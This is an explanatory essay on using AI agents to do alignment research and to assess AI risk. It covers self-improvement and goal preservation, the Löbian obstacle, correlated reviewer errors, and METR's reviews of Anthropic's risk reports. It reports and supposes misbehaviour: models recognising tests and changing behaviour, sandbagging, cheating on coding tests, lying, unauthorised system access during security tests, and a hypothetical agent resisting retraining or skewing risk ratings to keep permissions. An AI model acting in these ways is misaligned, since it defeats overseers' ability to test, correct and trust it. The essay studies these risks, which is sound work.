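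Neither Chen and colleagues nor Anthropic treats this as a direct comparison, because the people could not see how their ideas performed and revise them. The agents tried about 150 methods for each fault and learned from the results. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be partly due to luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. People might have done better on some of these faults with a second attempt.

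Anthropic's figures for deception make the agents' lead over people look especially large because they compare the agents' best methods, which closed 85% of the gap, with the average of six human proposals, which closed 20%. Anthropic says the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human one.

The agents are clearly faster and cheaper. Running one cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150. Chen and colleagues also compared 30 new runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the human ideas made no difference. So once people have built good tests, the agents may not need an expert to tell them where to start, although they still relied on literature that people had written.

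### Training a stronger model

Most of these experiments involved a strong model repairing much weaker ones. For a developer that wants AI to help make its next model safe, it matters more whether a weaker model can repair a stronger one. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 try to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Opus 4.8 scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a general index of capability.

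Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten faults together, because repairing one can make another worse. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

That result probably overstates how well the repair worked. Petri was an independent check in the main experiment, but here Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri score. Optimising for a test can bring a model's score close to that of a better-behaved model even if its behaviour remains worse. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Still, a somewhat weaker model found a cheap way to reduce known faults in a stronger one from the same developer.

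### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on research tasks that had no score to improve. The agents worked on the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so they could not look up the answers. One question was about the structure of the "personas" that language models adopt and how well people can control them, and the other was how to detect when the tabular data a model receives no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

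They rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the one on detection got a 1.

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Kirgis et al. had surveyed 11 colleagues beforehand, and nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

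The agents were much worse at judging what their experiments meant. Their initial ideas resembled those of the original authors, but they abandoned the ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the resulting paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agents also had to consult AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the same weaknesses, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

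Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the graders were confident in their verdicts, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with it.

Opus 4.8 did well in one study and badly in the other, so the type of work probably explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues' agents had a defined problem to fix, and a score showed within the hour whether they had fixed it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer and when they had enough evidence.

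Repairing the storage agent could require both kinds of work. Suppose the supplier writes a test with 500 volumes and asks an AI to reduce the number of wrong deletions. The AI trains the storage agent to spare any volume that a program has written to in the past month, and the agent gets a perfect score. But the company also keeps a list of recalled drugs, which nobody has changed for a year and which hospitals need in an emergency. The repaired agent deletes it. To prevent this, somebody has to notice that the test treats "recently changed" as "still needed", because no score on that test will show the mistake.

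### The dispute over handing safety research to AI

Some researchers hope that AI will eventually do this kind of thinking too. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to build a trustworthy, human-level AI researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

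Leike now works at Anthropic and remains optimistic. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable, but acknowledges worrying signs in earlier models. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike's warning that people still have to do the work.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts should be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence. If people could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could therefore build the AI researcher first and have its help with the rest. If they could not, the AI researcher might make it possible. Safety research that relied only on people could also fall behind, because AI may soon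 speed up the work of making AI more capable.

Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at doing this safely, but the chances depend on how well people can evaluate the research. The easiest research to evaluate aims to improve a number, as Chen and colleagues' agents did. Experimental science is harder to evaluate because experts have to interpret the results, but they have a good record of doing so in fields such as biology. Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual work, such as deciding which dangers to prepare for, because people can often evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. One hope is that AI could first do a great deal of experimental research, which would then help people evaluate conceptual work.

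John Wentworth is much more sceptical. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) starts from a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other and some in green ink. The client does not know enough to see that this is impossible. Wentworth argues that people who want an AI to solve alignment because they don't understand it would be in the same position. They might ask the wrong question, pick an AI that only sounds like an expert and accept a bad answer. They also could not improve by trial and error, because they would not know when they had failed. Wentworth advises people to learn more about alignment before they try to delegate it.

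A reviewer on the same forum replies that it is usually easier to check an idea than to come up with it. If that were false, somebody who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. This is true of much scientific work, and if it were not, Wentworth's argument would count against hiring almost any specialist. But people can only reject bad work if they can see what is wrong with it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that AI research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. This would be worse than finding no solution, because people would wrongly believe they had succeeded.

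Kirgis and colleagues' results can support either side. The graders easily recognised that the papers were bad, which is encouraging, but they had spent months on the same questions. Nobody will have that advantage when an AI works on a problem that people have not yet studied.

Another reply is that people can judge how an AI reasons without knowing the answer. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Clymer (2025) proposes training agents on questions that graders have no strong opinions about, and rewarding the agents for weighing evidence well and admitting important doubts. If those habits carried over to harder questions, the agents could reach better conclusions than the people who trained them. Developers could check this by giving an agent only what people knew in 2020 and seeing whether it made the discoveries that followed.

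Critics in the comments object that an agent trained to look like a careful researcher will look like one even if it isn't. Clymer accepts that the plan fails if the agents are already seriously misaligned. Kirgis and colleagues have so far come closest to running Clymer's check, and their agents did not make the discoveries.

One commenter points out that speeding up safety research does not require people to defer to AI. An agent that ran experiments quickly but had few good ideas could still save human researchers a lot of time. The evidence supports this more modest use well, at least where people have defined the fault and can measure it, but does not yet support letting AI decide which faults matter.

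### Whether an AI would want a better successor

Sonnet 5 trained a stronger model because people told it to. An AI with goals of its own might have reasons to refuse. According to a common argument about AI risk, almost any goal is easier to reach with greater abilities, so a capable AI would keep improving itself until people could no longer control it. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, replies that the AI would face an alignment problem too. A more capable successor might not share the AI's goals and might use its abilities to pursue something else.

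It makes little difference whether the AI builds a separate system or changes itself. If the change altered its goals, the new version would aim to protect those goals rather than restore the old ones. Salib doubts that an AI could foresee such a change and stop in time unless it had solved interpretability, the problem of working out what a model's internal calculations mean.

The strength of the argument depends on how likely the AI's goal is to survive the improvement. Suppose an AI can achieve 40% of its goal as it is, and an improved version could achieve 90% if it kept the same goal and none of it if it didn't. The AI does better on average by improving itself whenever the chance that the goal survives is above 40 ÷ 90, or about 44%. With a 90% chance, it can expect to achieve 81% of its goal, so it would accept a one-in-ten risk of creating a powerful system with a different goal,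 even though people might find that risk far too high.

An AI also has to recognise the danger that self-improvement poses to its goals before that danger can deter it. In an interview with Lawfare, Salib says that runaway self-improvement becomes less likely if AI learns to see this danger before it learns to improve itself. Some improvements, such as running the same program on faster chips, would hardly threaten the AI's goals. Its reluctance also might not matter if its developer trained the successor anyway.

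Even if Salib is right, the AI would be reducing a risk to its own goals, which may not be a risk to people. Suppose the storage agent cares only about its budget, and the supplier wants to retrain it to care about the hospitals as well. The agent would have reason to avoid this change, because the new version would spend money on copies, but protecting its goals in this way would preserve the fault the supplier wants to fix.

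### What a reasoner can prove about its successor

An AI that wanted to be sure about its successor could try to prove that the successor was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a difficulty with this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered agents that rely on logical proof, and the problem arises as follows:

1. An agent acts only when it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe.
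2. It wants to build a faster successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule.
3. It can't predict everything the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will act only on a proof of safety.
4. To approve the successor, it therefore has to prove that whatever these axioms prove to be safe really is safe.
5. It can't do this in general, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

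Löb's theorem applies to any system of axioms that can be used to do ordinary arithmetic and to reason about the system's own proofs. If such a system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true", it can also prove S.

An agent that could prove "if I can prove that deleting this volume is safe, then it is safe" could also prove that the deletion is safe without looking at the volume. If it could prove the same kind of statement for every claim, it could prove anything, including that 1 equals 2. So an agent with consistent axioms can't prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy, and it can't prove this about a successor with the same axioms either.

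The theorem does not imply that the successor is dangerous. The agent could still check any particular proof the successor showed it. It could also approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would have to build a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the last. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that this area of research gets its name because an agent that creates copies or successors of the same kind is said to "tile" itself, like a pattern repeated across a floor.

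The obstacle may not arise in reasoning about probabilities, which is what most practical reasoning involves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent might be 99% confident in its successor without proving that the successor is always right. Armstrong did not show when such trust would last, so Demski and colleagues looked for conditions under which an agent would have no reason to change itself.

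Researchers have studied agents that follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. In a standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. But after heads, many agents would refuse, because paying now only loses them $10. Such an agent would have wanted to modify itself beforehand so that it would pay, whereas an updateless agent doesn't need to because it pays anyway.

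Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent which chooses its whole plan at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that only the agent's outward behaviour affects how well it does. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan then produces the same behaviour without it and does equally well. They find the result unsatisfying because a real agent can't work out its response to every possible situation in advance, and has to trust a later version of itself whose decisions it can't yet predict.

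An agent that makes one decision at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that it presses red the other time, red is worth $3.50 on average and green only $3, so it presses red and may miss the better outcome. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues can rule this out by assuming that the agent never faces such problems, but they admit that their result relies too heavily on this assumption. They also explore weaker assumptions and describe all their results as sketches.

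These results have little bearing on models like Claude, partly because they assume that every self-modification works as intended. That assumption excludes the accident Salib has in mind, in which an AI tries to make its successor more capable and mistakenly changes the successor's goals. Training a language model has side effects, which is why Chen and colleagues rejected any training data that reduced one of Opus 4.8's faults but made another significantly worse.

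## Checking an AI's assessment of itself

An AI may be unable to prove that its own reasoning is sound, but somebody else can still check it. Safety-critical industries require independent checks of this kind. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes how a company that builds care robots needs an independent body to assess its safety analysis before it can certify them. IEC 61508, a widely used standard for electronic safety systems, requires more independence as the possible consequences get worse, from a colleague when little is at stake to a separate organisation when many people could die.

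Outside reviewers are useful because they know things the analyst doesn't and gain nothing from a favourable result. An AI that reviews its own analysis, or a copy's, may offer neither advantage.

### Shared errors and interests

Suppose an analyst and a reviewer each miss a hazard 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If their errors are correlated, the formula is:

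chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance that each misses the hazard, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If p is 0.3 and ρ is 0.6, the chance that both miss it is 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 21.6%. Out of 100 hazards, about 22 would get past both of them, compared with nine if their misses were uncorrelated.

The reviewer would still find 70% of all hazards, so it would score just as well when tested alone. But it would find only 28% of the hazards the analyst missed, which are the ones that matter. A weaker reviewer with different blind spots would be more useful. If a person missed half of all hazards, independently of the analyst, only 15% would get past both.

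The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption, but a company could measure the real figure by planting known hazards in a system description and recording which ones the analyst and the reviewer each miss. This would work only for hazards that people understand well enough to plant.

An older model may not be an independent reviewer of a newer one. Anthropic's share-offering document of October 2026 warns that models could pass flaws on to later models, and that these flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The older model might then overlook a flaw it had passed on.

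An interest in the result is a separate problem, because it can distort the judgement even of a reviewer that knows all the facts. The storage agent might have good evidence that a volume is live and still rate the deletion as safe if it would lose its permissions for giving a high risk rating. The supplier could test for this by asking the agent to rate the same volumes twice, once with and once without being told that high ratings would lead to tighter limits. If the ratings were lower when it had been told, the agent's interest would be the likely cause. This test would not detect a shared error, which would affect both sets of ratings equally.

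### Models that judge their own work

Language models sometimes rate their own output more highly than other output of the same quality, which researchers call self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found it in GPT-4 and Llama 2. They also trained models to recognise their own writing better, and the better a model was at this, the more it favoured that writing. Those models are old, and Anthropic has reported only a small bias in Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model from 2026.

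As with the storage agent's low estimates, a small bias changes a decision only when the case is close to the threshold for acting. Self-preference is also only a partial guide to how well a model analyses its own risks, because a model could judge its own essays fairly and still underestimate the harm it might do.

A model can affect its own assessment without giving itself a rating. Anthropic has stated that Claude Opus 4.6 helped to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, the software that runs and scores its tests. Debugging often involves judgement, such as deciding whether a test that stops because the model took too long counts as a failure. A model could reasonably decide that it doesn't, which would raise its own score. Someone outside the project could check this by reading the model's changes and running the tests again without them.

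In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that Opus 4.6 could not undermine the assessment of its alignment, partly because the model had limited reliability on complex tasks and little opportunity to collude with other copies. The report also concluded that the model's ability to deceive was too weak to invalidate the evidence. Such arguments become weaker as models improve. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview gave less weight to the good record of earlier models because the jump in ability was larger than before. It also admitted errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not think these errors made Mythos Preview dangerous, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

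The October filing also says that models assigned to assess other models have misbehaved. This is important if it is true of the models developers now rely on, but the filing covers it in one sentence and describes no methods, so outsiders can't tell how often it happened or how serious it was.

AI reviewers can still be useful. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The evidence for the cheating is stronger because a person can check each reported case against the record, whereas a reviewer's report that it found nothing gives a person nothing specific to confirm.

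### Models that recognise a test

Even an honest and independent reviewer can reach the wrong conclusion if the model behaves differently during tests. Anthropic discussed this problem, which researchers call evaluation awareness, in its August 2026 Risk Report. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models had in some cases recognised a test and changed their behaviour. The company thought its models might be recognising tests more often than its researchers believed. A model could also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to face less monitoring.

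Suppose the storage agent deletes 10% of live volumes without a copy when it is at work, but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will fail 2% of them, and its real failure rate will be five times the measured one, however many tests the supplier runs.

Researchers could discard the tests in which the agent writes that it may be in a test. If it writes this in half of the tests it recognises, they would discard 40 out of 100 tests and keep 60. The agent would have recognised 40 of those 60 without writing so, and would fail two of the other 20. The measured failure rate would rise to 3.3%, still a third of the real rate.

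Anthropic's researchers took a similar precaution in a series of audits. Anthropic says they chose their main case studies from records in which the model did not say it was being evaluated, and acknowledges that this is far from enough. The company also reported some "concerning hints" related to evaluation awareness in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, the model that ran the alignment repairs described earlier and checked them for cheating.

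Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise. According to Kumari, Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real records of the model's work inside the company and supports them with realistic infrastructure. It also monitors models after release, so it does not rely entirely on tests. But Anthropic still describes models' potential awareness of evaluations as "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" in its prospectus, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026).

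Monitoring and testing can fail together. The *Alignment Risk Update* estimates the risk that Mythos Preview would attempt something harmful separately from the risk that it would succeed despite Anthropic's safeguards. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance that tests have missed a harmful tendency and a 10% chance that monitors would miss the resulting action. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.5%. But a model that is good at recognising tests may also be good at noticing gaps in monitoring. If monitors had a 60% chance of failing when tests had failed, the chance that both fail would be 3%, six times as high. Anthropic accepts the underlying point. Kumari reports its view that people should be less confident that models can't exploit gaps in oversight if models understand that oversight better than researchers believe.

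### How an AI's draft can narrow a person's search

People and language models have different blind spots, but a human reviewer who reads the AI's analysis first may stop looking where the AI didn't look, and so share its errors. Siddique calls this the "competence shadow" and divides it into four effects. In the table, "ability left" is the share of a reviewer's skill at finding new hazards that remains after each effect. The values are Siddique's own illustrative estimates, and nobody has measured them in real safety work.

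| Effect | What happens | Ability left |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The reviewer thinks mainly about the kinds of hazard on the AI's list | 80% |
| Attention | The reviewer spends most of the time checking the list and little on searching for omissions | 30% |
| Confidence | The reviewer drops some findings because the AI did not mention them | 70% |
| Time pressure | Managers see how fast the AI works and shorten the schedule | 60% |

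Siddique multiplies the four values, which gives about 10%. If a person working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%, the share that they find together is:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

The AI finds 65% of the hazards. The reviewer would normally find 85% of the remaining 35%, but reading the AI's draft has cut that rate to a tenth, or 8.5%. Together they find 68%, less than the 85% the reviewer would have found alone.

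Siddique compares this with three other ways to divide the work:

| Arrangement | How it works | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI writes a draft and people review it | 68% |
| Separate analyses | People and the AI work without seeing each other's lists, and a lead analyst combines them | 88% |
| AI as assistant | People do the analysis and the AI does the formatting and cross-referencing | 84% |
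| Person first | A person writes a list and then asks the AI what is missing | 90% |

The ranking is less certain than it looks. The 88% for separate analyses assumes three human analysts, while the other figures in the table assume one. With one analyst, the same formula gives 84%, slightly less than a person finds alone. The formula assumes that everyone misses the same 12% of hazards, so no number of analysts could find more than 88%. The calculation for a person working alone has no such limit, which makes the comparison unfair.

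Siddique also gives a rule for when it is safe to let the AI go first. On these estimates, Siddique says the AI would have to find at least 74% of the hazards for the team to match a person working alone, but the paper's formula gives 84%. If the AI found 74% of them, the team would find only about 76%.

In this example, reading the AI's draft first makes the result worse only if reviewers keep less than about 67% of their ability to find new hazards. Siddique's estimate of 10% is far below that, partly because it rests on the assumption that a reviewer who spends 30% of the time searching finds only 30% as much. People often find the obvious omissions in the first hour, so reviewers could lose much less of their ability than Siddique estimates.

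Some evidence suggests the effect is real. Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks the AI was bad at. The consultants were not looking for hazards, so the experiment supports the general worry but not the numbers in the table.

The person-first arrangement is attractive because it can be quick. The storage manager could spend ten minutes listing what might depend on the volume before opening the agent's analysis. The manager might then remember the billing program that nobody had told the agent about, but might never think of it after reading a list with every blank filled in. This would work for a decision about the agent's permissions, though not for each of its commands.

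Siddique points out that an outside assessor can't tell from the result which arrangement a company used. A table of hazards that engineers worked out may look identical to one that an AI wrote and a tired engineer approved. The assessor therefore needs a record of who wrote what and in which order.

### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

Outside reviewers have examined several of Anthropic's risk reports. For a pilot report in 2025, METR and an internal Anthropic team both saw evidence that the public did not. Anthropic says both endorsed its assessment of the level of risk but questioned some of the arguments and evidence.

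METR reached a similar verdict on part of the February 2026 report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, its answer options were not detailed enough and its questions were badly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

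A correct conclusion can still rest on a poor method, and this matters because the developer may use the same method on a more dangerous model. METR also noticed a gap in Anthropic's argument, which concentrated on AI that could fully automate research, even though AI might speed up research considerably before then. METR's later investigation found signs of such a speed-up.

METR had good reason to distrust the survey. In a trial it ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The programmers thought the tools had made them 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with the tools, according to the results reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Newer tools are much better, but the trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them.

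Preparing for an outside review can also lead a company to find mistakes in its own checks. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by using AI agents to search about 141,000 records of the models' work. Anthropic later acknowledged that the search had missed a set of records. Its staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR's review, and the missing records contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

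Other errors last longer. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. In February, the company had called the risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It revised that assessment because of the gap.

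### Measuring how much AI speeds up research

Anthropic and METR have both tried to measure how much AI contributes to AI research. If AI makes its own successors more quickly, people have less time to check each one.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might favour work by Claude or credit Claude with ideas that came from a person. Anthropic could check for these errors by asking people to rate a sample of the same projects from records that did not show which contributions were Claude's.

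METR measured the pace of progress instead. It spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, quotes much of METR's November 2026 report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

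Either measure can change without the other. If Claude led hundreds of projects that came to nothing, its share of the research would rise without any change in progress. Progress might also double while Claude's share was zero, if it helped people with every project but led none. METR's account is closer to this second case, since staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. Anthropic's figure can therefore show how responsibility for the work is shifting, while METR's can show whether the models are improving faster.

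METR's figure alone does not show that AI caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8 and other causes 0.2. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI would be making research about 1.7 times as fast.

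That is compatible with Anthropic's August report, which said AI had made research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR read both the public and private versions of that report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR could make that comparison only because it had access to the private version.

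Inside access also helped METR judge what staff said about themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. A person who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

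METR's figure also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that a computer can easily mark, and progress on these may be faster than on the open-ended research where Opus 4.8 did badly. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

### What redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say only that text was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it. Readers can see the 1.9 figure and the reasoning behind it, but not METR's analysis of what might slow progress. They have to take METR's word that it found no major obstacle for the next 12 months, and METR itself had little confidence in that conclusion.

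Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The concern is reasonable, but it means that the company under review decides what the public may see, and the company has a commercial interest in that decision.

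One remedy for redaction is to let more reviewers see the full text. For the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic gave the unredacted version to its technical staff, promised it to some outside reviewers, and said it would ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. Redactions also matter less when the conclusions don't depend on the hidden text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

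METR is not completely independent either. METR's *Featured Research* says that it takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it free access to their models. A company could stop cooperating if it disliked the results, and METR has no legal power to demand documents. METR also sometimes relies on the models it studies. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used published figures to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, and Claude checked the mathematics. Others at METR disagreed with the estimate. Kwa's calculation is public, so an outsider could easily find an error in the algebra, but an error in METR's November analysis would be much harder to find.

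### What to ask for

When METR assessed GPT-5, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Anyone deciding whether to accept an AI's analysis of itself could ask for the following:

- **The losses it covers, and who chose them.** The *Alignment Risk Update* excludes "honest mistakes", for example, so a similar analysis of the storage agent would not cover a deletion made in error.
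- **A record of who did what.** It should show which parts of the analysis, the tests and the scoring an AI produced, and any changes a model made to the software that tested it.
- **A list of hazards that people wrote before they saw the AI's list.**
- **Results for planted hazards.** These should show how often the analyst and the reviewer missed the same ones.
- **Evidence from ordinary work as well as tests,** with an estimate of how often the model recognised that it was in a test.
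- **A review by someone outside the developer,** with a statement of what the reviewer saw, what the developer removed and whether the conclusions depend on it.
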